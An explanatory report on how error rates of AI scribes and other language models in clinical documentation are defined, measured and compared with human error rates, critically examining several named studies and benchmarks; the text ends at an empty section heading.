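# Error rates of language models in clinical notes and similar high-stakes tasks, compared with human error rates

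## What counts as an error when a language model writes from a fixed source?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text and writes by predicting what comes next. Clinics and hospitals use such models to draft notes of consultations and summaries of patients' stays, and lawyers use them for legal research. A reader can check the output against an existing source, such as a recording, a patient's file or a body of case law. These are *bounded tasks*, meaning that a fixed source should support everything in the output. A *hallucination* is content in the output that the source does not support. An *omission* is relevant source content that is missing from the output. Either is a *major error* if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis, the treatment or another consequential decision.

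People make these mistakes too. Their error rate on the same task is the *human baseline*, which is needed to judge whether a model's rate is good or bad. A fair comparison defines and counts errors the same way for people and models, but the published figures rarely allow this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of 1.47 to 61.6 per cent for hallucination rates in the literature. Some of that spread comes from differences between systems and tasks, but studies also define "error" and "rate" differently.

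### How an AI scribe produces a note

Much of the clinical evidence concerns *AI scribes*, products that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. As Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, the product records the conversation, converts speech to text, and builds a document from the transcript and the user's instructions. A clinician then edits the draft and signs it. Errors can enter at any of these steps.

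A microphone picks up only what people say aloud. If a doctor looks into a patient's left ear without comment, the finding isn't in the recording, and the scribe can only leave it out or make it up. The scribe may also lack background that the doctor has on screen. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes without giving them the patient's record. Two received replayed audio and one received the transcript. Some of the notes contained invented patient identities and dates, and a connection to the record would often have supplied the real ones.

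Speech recognition adds mistakes of its own, especially in drug names. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists working in Dutch describe a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a phrase meaning that the patient reports no fun. A wrong dose that looks plausible is harder to spot than errors this odd.

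However, a flawed transcript does not always produce a flawed note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha et al., 2025) rated the transcripts and notes of six products separately. One product's transcript was rated only "good" but its note was rated "excellent", and another product had the reverse result. The language model can use context to correct a garbled sentence, but it can also make mistakes when the transcript is accurate.

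The product next passes the transcript to the language model with a *prompt*, the written instructions, and usually a *template*, a set of headings to fill. If the consultation supplied nothing to put under a heading, the model risks inventing something to fill it. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested prompts that forbade any content absent from the transcript and told the model to write "not mentioned" when information was missing. Different models can also produce different notes from the same prompt, as they did in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*.

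The draft arrives about a minute after a 15-minute consultation, according to Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's editorial *AI Scribes* (2026). To write it, the model has to select what matters, condense it, turn everyday speech into clinical terms and sort the result under headings, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps. The Dutch-speaking cardiologists once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft for a patient who had described a history of cancer, although no cardiologist would give that advice in a heart clinic.

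The clinician checks the draft last and remains responsible for the signed note. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that an omission, unlike a wrong statement, leaves nothing on the page for the clinician to notice. Omissions are therefore harder to catch, because the clinician has to recall the missing detail, perhaps several patients later. Biro and colleagues, Foo and colleagues and Fox and colleagues all measured drafts before any clinician had corrected them, so their figures cover the errors that reach the clinician, not those that remain in the patient's record.

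### What a SOAP note contains

Many scribes write in the SOAP format, whose letters stand for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. A template that Asgari and colleagues used shows what belongs where:

- Subjective: the patient's account of the symptoms, past illnesses, social history such as smoking, and current medications with dose and frequency.
- Objective: blood pressure, pulse and other vital signs, the findings of the physical examination, and test results.
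- Assessment: the main problem and the diagnosis as the physician describes them, with a list of active and past problems.
- Plan: prescriptions, tests, referrals, advice to the patient and follow-up.

Later readers use a note's headings to judge how much weight to give each statement. "Rash on both arms" is something the patient reported if it appears under the subjective heading, and something a clinician saw if it appears under the objective heading. Fox and colleagues found notes from two of their three products that contained a physical examination for a telephone consultation, where none could have taken place. The scribes had rewritten the patient's history as the doctor's observation, which would mislead a reader even if every word describing the symptom matched the transcript.

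### Faithful to the source or true of the world

Computer scientists who study generated text distinguish *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the source, from *factuality*, which is agreement with the world. Text can have one without the other. Suppose a patient tells the doctor that her father had a heart attack at 60, when he was actually 66. A note that gives his age as 60 is faithful to the conversation, though false. Writing 66 would be unfaithful, and would count as a hallucination in a bounded task even though it is true, because nobody mentioned that age.

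This case affects how doctors score. Foo and colleagues had general practitioners write their own notes of simulated consultations, and other practitioners rated those notes without knowing who or what had written them. The rating scale required all content to be verifiable from a video or transcript. The raters therefore marked doctors down for hallucination when they recorded a high body mass index after a conversation that had covered only weight, or listed a liver function test after saying only "let's get some blood tests done", even though the doctor presumably knew which test to order.

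Whether such an inference counts as an error depends on the *review standard*, the rule a reviewer uses to accept or reject a suspected error. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing instruction, the share of suspected errors accepted rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent.

A summary has to leave out most of the conversation, so a missing sentence is an error only if it was relevant. Reviewers in the study by Asgari and colleagues marked a transcript sentence as omitted when it was clinically relevant and absent from the note. Deciding what is relevant takes further judgement, and competent doctors can disagree about what belongs in the record even when they agree on what was said.

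### Why closed-book hallucination rates say little about notes

Much higher hallucination rates circulate for the newest models, and they come from a different kind of test. In a *closed-book* question the model has no source to consult and must answer from what it retained in training. AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, works this way. When the firm launched it, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests encourage guessing, because they give credit for right answers and take nothing away for wrong ones. The current version covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as follows:

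hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Among the questions a model could not answer correctly, the rate is the share on which it guessed wrong instead of admitting ignorance or giving a partial answer.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48 of every 100 questions correctly and failed on 52, and 4 per cent of 52 is about two wrong answers. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rate of 11 per cent but failed on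 only 42 questions in 100, which makes about five wrong answers.

A model with a lower rate can still be worse overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, yet it scored slightly above Gemini 4 Argon on the test's net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, because it answered more questions correctly.

Unlike a model taking AA-Omniscience, a scribe has the facts in a transcript and must carry them over without loss or distortion. Whether a model guesses or admits ignorance about obscure case law may not predict whether it will copy a drug dose correctly or omit an allergy. A habit of guessing is probably most relevant when the transcript has nothing to put under a template heading, since the model could invent an entry, but AA-Omniscience does not test that. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test that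 is much closer to a scribe's task. It checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

### Two ways of classifying errors

Two classifications of errors recur in the research on clinical notes. Asgari and colleagues divide hallucinations into four types and count omissions separately. Biro and colleagues sort all errors, including omissions, into four classes.

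An invented consultation can illustrate each. A woman tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for three weeks. She takes 5 mg of ramipril a day for high blood pressure, and penicillin once gave her a rash. She has never smoked, but her husband does. The doctor finds her chest clear and orders an X-ray.

| Scheme | Type | Meaning | Invented example in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Fabrication | Content with no basis in the consultation | "Start steroid inhaler", which nobody mentioned |
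| Asgari and colleagues | Negation | The opposite of what someone said | "No known drug allergies" |
| Asgari and colleagues | Context | A real detail in the wrong setting | "Smoker", a detail that belongs to the husband |
| Asgari and colleagues | Causality | A cause that nobody stated | "Cough due to ramipril" |
| Biro and colleagues | Omission | Key information is missing | No line about penicillin |
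| Biro and colleagues | Addition | Inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | "Drinks alcohol socially", which never came up |
| Biro and colleagues | Wrong output | Incorrect content | "Ramipril 10 mg" |
| Biro and colleagues | Irrelevant or misplaced text | Correct, but unsuitable in the clinical context | Three lines on the husband's attempts to stop smoking |

The causal statement is a hallucination because neither the patient nor the doctor linked the cough to ramipril. It may well be right, since ramipril causes a dry cough in some people.

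The two schemes can classify the same error differently. Asgari and colleagues count "No known drug allergies" as a negation. Under the other scheme, one reviewer might call it a wrong output and another an omission of the penicillin rash. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a similar mistake by a scribe that also processes video. The scribe recorded a prawn allergy as nil known, which the researchers classed as an error of commission, meaning incorrect content. If omissions make up most of one product's errors and few of another's, the difference may therefore be partly due to how the errors were classified.

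### One error, several rates

An error rate is a count of errors divided by a count of notes, sentences, facts or cases. The unit a study uses for the second count is its *denominator*. The following ten-sentence note of the invented consultation contains one error.

1. Dry cough for three weeks.
2. No fever, no breathlessness.
3. Takes ramipril 5 mg once daily for high blood pressure.
4. No known drug allergies.
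5. Has never smoked.
6. Chest clear.
7. Oxygen saturation 98 per cent, temperature 36.8 °C.
8. Persistent cough, cause not yet established.
9. Chest X-ray this week.
10. Review in two weeks, sooner if breathless.

Sentence 4 is wrong. The ten sentences contain about 20 facts, counting the drug, its dose, its frequency and its purpose as four. The table gives the error rate for this note alone and for a batch that adds 19 error-free notes of the same length.

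| What the study counts | This note alone | Batch of 20 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least one error | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Sentences with an error | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Incorrect facts | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 400 (0.25%) |
| Errors per note | 1 | 0.05 |

The patient's risk from a penicillin prescription is the same in every row. A company that wanted a small number could truthfully advertise 0.25 per cent, and a critic could truthfully say that one note in 20 is wrong. Longer notes also leave more room for error, which raises the rate per note, while padding a note with safe, obvious sentences lowers the rate per sentence.

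Studies use all of these units. Biro and colleagues found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, an average of 2.9 per note, but all of the errors were in 31 of the notes (70 per cent). The study of the video-enabled scribe counted single data points, such as a drug's name or strength, and found 46 of 2,160 wrong, or 2 per cent. Asgari and colleagues divided hallucinations by the number of sentences in the notes, which gave the figure of 1.47 per cent, but divided omissions by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which was almost four times as large. Because the two percentages have different bases, adding them does not give a total error rate.

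The numerator of an error rate needs the same care. Fox and colleagues ran twelve separate searches over each note, so they could find the same mistake more than once. They estimated that their 618 verified findings represented about 265 distinct errors. They therefore gave their main result as the share of notes with at least one verified failure, which duplicates cannot inflate. That share was 31.3 per cent.

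## How was the 1.47 per cent hallucination rate for clinical notes measured?

The 1.47 per cent rate, the lowest in the range that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives, is an average over 18 experiments. Asgari and colleagues ran the experiments to find better prompts for an AI scribe and published the results in May 2025. They all worked for TORTUS, the London company that makes the scribe. Later publications, such as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), cite the figure when discussing language models in healthcare generally, but the experiments tested only one model, GPT-4, on a small set of transcripts.

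### The transcripts and the reviewers

Nearly all the transcripts came from *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022), a public set of mock primary-care consultations. Seven clinicians interviewed 57 actors through telemedicine software. Each actor had studied a card describing the background, symptoms and medications of a patient with a common complaint, such as a urinary infection or a migraine. The consultations lasted nine minutes on average, and experienced transcribers typed up the recordings.

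Writing a note from a typed transcript is easier than writing one from speech, as a scribe does in a clinic. Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues also ran six speech-recognition systems on the recordings and compared the results with the human-typed transcripts. The most accurate system had a word error rate of 30.9 per cent, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the human transcript. Speech recognition has improved since 2022, but the 1.47 per cent rate doesn't include any errors these systems still add.

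In each experiment, the model wrote one note for each of 25 transcripts and was prompted the same way every time. Asgari and colleagues kept the number low to limit the annotation work. They used a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and set the *temperature*, which controls how random the output is, to zero. The study does not measure how much a note would vary if the model wrote it again.

Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check the notes, trained them and paid them £5 per note. The doctors used CREOLA, an annotation platform that TORTUS built. Two doctors reviewed each note, checking its sentences against the transcript for hallucinations and the transcript's sentences against the note for omissions. They graded each error as major or minor. If they disagreed, a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

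This procedure could miss errors. For the £5, a doctor had to judge about 29 note sentences and 110 transcript sentences. The senior clinician could settle disagreements between the two doctors, but an error that both overlooked caused no disagreement. Asgari and colleagues do not report how often the two doctors agreed, which would have given some idea of how many errors both missed.

The review was strict in another respect. A line from one note in the paper's *Supplementary materials* describes a chronic cough as "possibly exacerbated by smoking". A reviewer commented that the assessment was accurate but marked it as a minor hallucination because nobody had stated it in the consultation. The same line appears twice in the list of examples, once as a fabrication and once as an assumed cause, so even this study did not separate the types clearly.

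### What the reviewers found

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences marked | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of these, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 were errors of context and 20 were errors of causality. One major fabrication was an urgent emergency department referral that was not in the transcript. A major negation read "No other significant symptoms", although the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot. In another note, the model wrote that a patient's chest pain was possibly due to stress, a link the doctor had not made. Reviewers graded some hallucinations as minor, including invented advice to rest and keep taking a painkiller.

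Asgari and colleagues report that major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21 per cent), the assessment (10.5 per cent) and the symptoms (5.2 per cent). These percentages correspond to 40, 20 and 10 of all 191 hallucinations, but do not match whole numbers out of the 84 major ones. If 191 is the base, the plan contained 40 of the 84 major hallucinations, or almost half. An invented line in the plan is especially dangerous because the plan often gives instructions to colleagues or the patient.

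Of the major omissions, 55 per cent concerned the patient's current problem, 35 per cent concerned past illnesses, medications, allergies, or family and social history, and 10 per cent concerned explanations and plans. One note left out a racing heart that, according to the reviewer, pointed towards a blood clot in the lung or an infection. Another left out that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs of cigarettes a day.

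Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of hallucinations were major. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77 per cent. The hallucination rate alone therefore leaves out most of the serious errors that the doctors found.

The omission rate of 3.45 per cent would also be higher if it were calculated only from the sentences that belonged in a note. The 49,590 transcript sentences include greetings, repeated questions and replies such as "okay", which do not belong there. The paper does not give a rate that excludes them.

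### What changing the prompt did

Experiments 1 and 2 used prompts that TORTUS was already using in its product. In later experiments, Asgari and colleagues changed the wording, the layout of the note or the number of steps, and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on the same transcripts. The table gives the counts for five experiments, each with 25 notes.

| Experiment | Method | Hallucinations (major) | Omissions (major) |
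|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt, first version | 9 (4) | 138 (24) |
| 8 | Structured prompt with a SOAP template and more writing rules | 8 (1) | 84 (10) |
| 5 | List of facts first, then the note | 54 (25) | 235 (47) |
| 6 | Fixed fields for a record system, first version | 4 (not stated) | 191 (61) |
| 11 | Fixed fields, final version | 3 (2) | 54 (0) |

In experiments 3 and 8, Asgari and colleagues told the model to add nothing that was absent from the transcript. For experiment 8, they switched to a SOAP template, removed a warning that every decision was "life or death", and added rules. The model had to record every important negative finding, such as the absence of fever, and always state whether the patient had drug allergies. It also had to keep symptoms out of the examination findings and preserve any quantities. Because these changes were made together, the comparison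 cannot show which of them helped.

Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. In its own summary of the study, *CREOLA* (2025), the company TORTUS presents the fall in major hallucinations as a 75 per cent reduction. Five events are too few to support that claim. If each of the five had been equally likely to occur in either experiment, a split at least as uneven as four to one would still happen three times in eight. Minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 7, so the total fell only from 9 to 8. Asgari and colleagues noted the rise in their 2024 preprint but not in the text of the journal version.

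The drop in omissions, from 138 to 84, is much harder to explain by chance. A rule to record every negative finding would also be expected to reduce omissions. The same rule may explain the extra minor hallucinations, since a model that records more negative findings has more chances to get one wrong.

In experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of single facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29, while major omissions roughly doubled. Asgari and colleagues judged the increase too large for the method to be useful and did not assess its safety further. They do not explain why errors increased. One possible reason is that a fact on a list lacks context, such as who said it or whether the doctor later corrected it. A mistake in the first step would also carry over into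 the note.

In experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11, the model had to fill in named fields in a fixed structure, to suit an electronic record system that many British general practices use. The first version made 61 major omissions in 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues then added writing rules like those of experiment 8, described the fields more clearly and forbade extra headings. By experiment 11 there were no major omissions, and minor ones had fallen from 130 to 54. Hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3.

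They also tried a second pass, in which the model reviewed and revised its own draft. In experiment 14 this gave slightly fewer major omissions and minor hallucinations than in experiment 8. Experiment 16 used a new method for producing customised notes and had more major hallucinations and minor omissions than experiment 8.

### Which notes went into the average

The 1.47 per cent rate combines results from all these configurations, including those that TORTUS rejected, so it is not the error rate of any one system. Experiment 5 produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, or 28 per cent. Without it, the rate would be about 1.1 per cent, assuming its notes were of average length. Experiment 15 started from a type of note with many hallucinations and omissions, to test whether a revision step could repair it.

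The average appears to include notes written by clinicians. In experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes from the transcripts to provide a benchmark. Experiment 18 used ACI-Bench, a public set of American consultations, instead of PriMock57. Yet Asgari and colleagues describe all 450 notes as the output of a language model working from PriMock57 transcripts. Eighteen experiments of 25 notes each make 450, so the total must include the clinicians' notes unless another experiment was larger than the paper states.

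Including the clinicians' 25 notes probably makes little difference to the rate. The model's notes in experiment 8 had one major hallucination, and the clinicians' notes had slightly more. If the 25 notes were of average length and contained between 0 and 20 hallucinated sentences, the rate for the model alone would be between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent. The error matters more as a sign of how carefully the paper describes its data, and the paper's summary of its methods also leaves out experiments 12 and 13.

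Several prompts instructed the model to write in bullet points and broken sentences, and the style rules for experiment 8 specified single words where possible. Many of the 12,999 items counted as sentences must therefore be short list entries, which lowers the rate per sentence.

### From sentences to notes

Doctors sign whole notes, so the share of notes with a hallucination tells them more than the share of sentences. Asgari and colleagues do not give that share, but their totals allow an estimate:

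12,999 sentences ÷ 450 notes = 28.9 sentences per note

191 hallucinated sentences ÷ 450 notes = 0.42 per note

Suppose that every sentence has the same 1.47 per cent chance of being a hallucination, regardless of the other sentences. The chance that a note of average length contains none is then 0.9853 multiplied by itself 28.9 times:

0.9853^28.9 ≈ 0.65

The remaining 35 per cent of notes would contain at least one hallucination. The same calculation for the 84 major hallucinations gives 17 per cent of notes.

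In reality, errors cluster, and when several fall in the same note, fewer notes are affected. The 54 hallucinations in experiment 5, for example, could affect at most 25 notes. Treating that experiment separately and assuming that errors are otherwise independent lowers the estimated share of affected notes from 35 to about 31 per cent overall, and to 28 per cent in the other 17 experiments. Some consultations are probably harder to summarise than others, which would lower the share further.

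The change of unit explains much of the apparent conflict with a later result. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 43.4 per cent of the notes that three commercial scribes produced from the PriMock57 consultations. That is about thirty times 1.47 per cent, but not far above 35 per cent. The 43.4 and 35 per cent figures are still not directly comparable, because Fox and colleagues counted omissions as well as hallucinations and used language models as reviewers.

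### How much the best result proves

Asgari and colleagues mainly emphasise their best configurations, which they say made fewer major errors than people do. Experiment 8 had one major hallucination in 25 notes, or 4 per cent. With so few notes, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from 0.1 to about 20 per cent. Experiment 11 had no major omissions, which is likewise compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent.

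Even these wide ranges are too favourable, because they are valid only if the choice of prompt did not depend on the results. Asgari and colleagues revised their prompts in response to the errors they saw and then scored the new prompts on the same transcripts. Prompts revised this way can end up suited to those consultations, and the best of many noisy results is probably partly due to luck. It would have been fairer to fix the prompt and then test it on the 32 PriMock57 consultations that the experiments had not used. Experiment 18 did use different consultations, but the text of the paper gives no separate counts for it.

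The study is also smaller than it looks because it reused transcripts. A sales summary from TORTUS describes the data as 450 simulated consultations in the British health service, but 450 is the number of notes. Most of them came from the same few consultations, which the model summarised repeatedly under different prompts. The results are therefore much better evidence of differences between prompts than of how the scribe would perform with a wider range of patients.

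Fox and colleagues point out that the study is not independent. People at TORTUS wrote the prompts, built the review platform and settled disagreements between the doctors. Two of them, Asgari and Dominic Pimenta, reviewed all the annotations and scored the effect of the errors on clinical safety. The paper discloses that all its authors were TORTUS employees but declares no competing interests. The counts could still be right, and the authors published their prompts and the failure of experiment 5, which a company interested only in advertising would have left out. But a result such as the fall from four major hallucinations to one depends on a few judgements about severity, and an outside arbiter would have made it more convincing.

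The model, GPT-4, is also more than three years old. TORTUS wrote in 2025 that newer models probably make fewer errors, which is plausible, but it gave no measurements.

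## What errors do commercial AI scribes make?

The 1.47 per cent rate comes from one company's tests of an older model on typed transcripts. More recently, Fox and colleagues tested three products that were already in use, with most of the testing done in August 2026. They found at least one verified error in 177 of 565 notes, or 31.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6 per cent).

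### How Fox and colleagues looked for errors

The 142 consultations were all 57 in PriMock57, 45 from the American set ACI-Bench, and 40 scripts that the researchers wrote. Thirty of the scripts contained traps, meaning details that scribes tend to mishandle. One of the researchers wrote the other ten without knowing about the traps, to check whether the traps inflated the error count. The paper calls the products Scribes A, B and C. Scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation, using two templates, so it produced half of all the notes.

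Language models did the searching and most of the checking:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven of these searches each looked for one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right. The twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 suspected errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each suspected error. The researchers dropped the 7,780 with low ratings and kept 5,898.
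3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining suspicion, with the full note and transcript in view. An error counted if neither model refuted it. If they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

About one in ten suspicions (618) remained after the third step. The models were told to reject a suspicion whenever they could justify it, which kept the total low.

Clinicians then checked small samples without knowing which suspected errors the models had rejected. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also included 13 suspected errors that the models had rated as important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors, so the models probably rejected many real errors, and 31.3 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high. However, the two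 clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with anything flagged as an error.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which develops tools for evaluating AI systems and so benefits if buyers worry about errors. The test did not include any Composo products. The researchers published their prompts and all 618 verified findings, but not the notes, because the scribes' terms of service restrict republication.

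### What the 31.3 per cent average combines

A verified error appeared in 21.3 per cent of notes from Scribe A, 40.4 per cent from Scribe B and 42.3 per cent from Scribe C. Giving the three products equal weight would raise the average to about 35 per cent. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, partly because Scribe A received transcripts while the other two had to convert audio to text.

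The rate also varied with the source of the consultations. It was 43.4 per cent for PriMock57, 28.3 per cent for ACI-Bench, 18.3 per cent for the scripts with traps and 13.5 per cent for those without. The researchers' own scripts therefore lowered the average. PriMock57's rate may be higher partly because some of its recordings have inaudible passages, which the scribes sometimes filled with invented details. The rate could be quite different in a clinic with different patients and recording conditions.

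Because the scribes had no access to patient records, Fox and colleagues also calculated the rate without counting invented identities and dates. This left 140 notes with an error, or 24.8 per cent. The other 37 notes had no verified errors of any other kind. Access to records might also prevent other errors, such as a wrong medication list, so the lower figure does not estimate the error rate of scribes with that access. With invented identities and dates excluded, Scribe B looked worst instead of Scribe C.

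A language model graded 476 of the 617 verified errors (77 per cent) as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change clinical action or safety. This is close to the definition of a major error. The percentage does not apply to all scribe errors, because the earlier steps had already removed most of the minor ones.

### The main kinds of failure

Fox and colleagues sorted their 618 findings into groups. The table shows eight of these groups, which together contain 400 findings. Some findings are duplicates, so the estimate of distinct errors better shows how common each failure was.

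| Failure | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Doctor's stated diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | A |
| Vague timing turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 | B, C |
| Physical examination recorded for a telephone call | 42 | 13 | 10 | B, C |
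| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | not stated | 11 | A, B, C |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | not stated | 4 | A, C |
| Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 2 | 1 | A, B |

**Allergies and medication.** In one consultation the doctor asked about allergies, the patient answered and the doctor prescribed a drug, but the note did not mention allergies. Other notes contained the wrong drug or dose. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and Scribe B recorded half that dose. Another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but Scribe C recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Scribe C also recorded Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

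In the most dangerous example in this group, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and Scribe B recorded a made-up aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so another clinician who trusted the note might have withheld it.

**Invented identity.** Scribe C described a patient as "a 32-year-old woman" although he had given his name as John Smith. When another patient's name was inaudible, it called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Scribes could also fill gaps this way for details that a patient record doesn't contain. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes correctly marked a detail as unknown.

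Invented dates are similar but usually less serious. One patient said the pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C wrote that it began on the morning of 9 August 2026. In a clinic, a scribe with access to the visit date can legitimately work out when "yesterday" was. The reviewing models rated only 2 of the 44 findings in this group as highly important.

**Examinations that never took place.** During one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. In another consultation, the patient had taken a temperature of 37°C at home. The scribe recorded it as 13.7°C and listed it among the measured vital signs. A reader would notice the impossible temperature, but a plausible description of a rash would not raise suspicion. Fox and colleagues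 could not calculate a rate for this failure because they did not know how many of the consultations were by telephone.

**AI scribes sometimes record plans as done.** One doctor planned to arrange an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) through reception, but Scribe C wrote that the clinic had performed it that day. A colleague might then look for a result that doesn't exist, or fail to book the test. Scribe C also turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. The two groups of errors of this kind contain 46 findings, 44 of them critical. These counts are probably too low, because the reviewing models accepted only 4.5 per cent of the suspected errors in this category, the lowest share of any category.

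A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and immediately took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made a similar mistake. The scribes treated a discarded idea as the final decision, rather than inventing a treatment the doctor never mentioned. All 11 findings come from this one consultation, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

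**Missing diagnoses.** Only Scribe A repeatedly left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. For example, one doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. These omissions make up 53 of Scribe A's 128 findings and occur with both of its templates, so the cause seems to be how the product structures its notes, which its maker could presumably change.

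### Earlier audits by human reviewers

Older studies relied on people to find the errors. Biro and colleagues tested two products before August 2024, using scripts they made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A medical resident (a doctor in specialist training) read the doctor's lines aloud and a researcher read the patient's. The residents then looked for errors in the draft notes, and two reviewers classified the errors.

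The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but the mix differed. Omissions made up 83 per cent of one product's errors and 54 per cent of the other's, while irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6 and 25 per cent respectively. This difference affects what a clinician should look for when checking a draft, but an average error rate would not show it.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test of completeness in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to four commercial scribes and one free one. Clinical experts had already listed the key elements that a note of each consultation should contain. On average, 26.3 per cent of these elements were missing, wrong or only partly correct.

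The free product got 46.1 per cent of the elements wrong or left them out, which considerably raised the average error rate across the five products. The other four had error rates of 16.7 to 23.3 per cent, with an average of 21.3 per cent. Omissions made up 76.3 per cent of all errors across the five products. All five products reported the same 35.8 per cent of the elements correctly, and all five failed on another 4.3 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent were correct in some products' notes but not in others'. Few elements were therefore impossible to document, and the choice of product affected which details were recorded correctly.

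Some of the errors come from speech recognition. The transcripts of the four commercial products contained an average of 13.9 errors that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of these reached it. Many of the medication errors seem to have started in the transcript. Other errors arose after transcription, such as omitting a diagnosis that the doctor had explicitly stated. Fox and colleagues later found the same failure in Scribe A.

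Two clinicians also rated the harm each error could cause if left uncorrected. An average of three errors per note could cause moderate to severe harm. Two products omitted a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The worst error concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor planned immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic, but the free product wrote that the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only after confirming an infection.

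Anderson and colleagues also scored the notes with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which rates nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, from one to five. Among the four commercial products, the one with the fewest errors had the lowest quality score, 35.0 out of 45. The product with the highest score, 39.4, missed or distorted 22.1 per cent of the key elements. A good quality score is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate.

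An earlier study, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), used the same 14 consultations to test ChatGPT-4 rather than a commercial scribe. The model received a professionally typed transcript of each consultation and a one-line request for a SOAP note, and produced three versions of each note. The notes contained an average of 23.6 errors per case, 86 per cent of them omissions, and only 53 per cent of the key elements were correct in all three versions. In the pneumonia case, ChatGPT-4 also postponed the decision to admit the patient. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the model is old and the one-line prompt gave it little guidance, but it shows that the same model can make different errors each time it documents the same consultation.

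### Physicians' ratings of their own drafts

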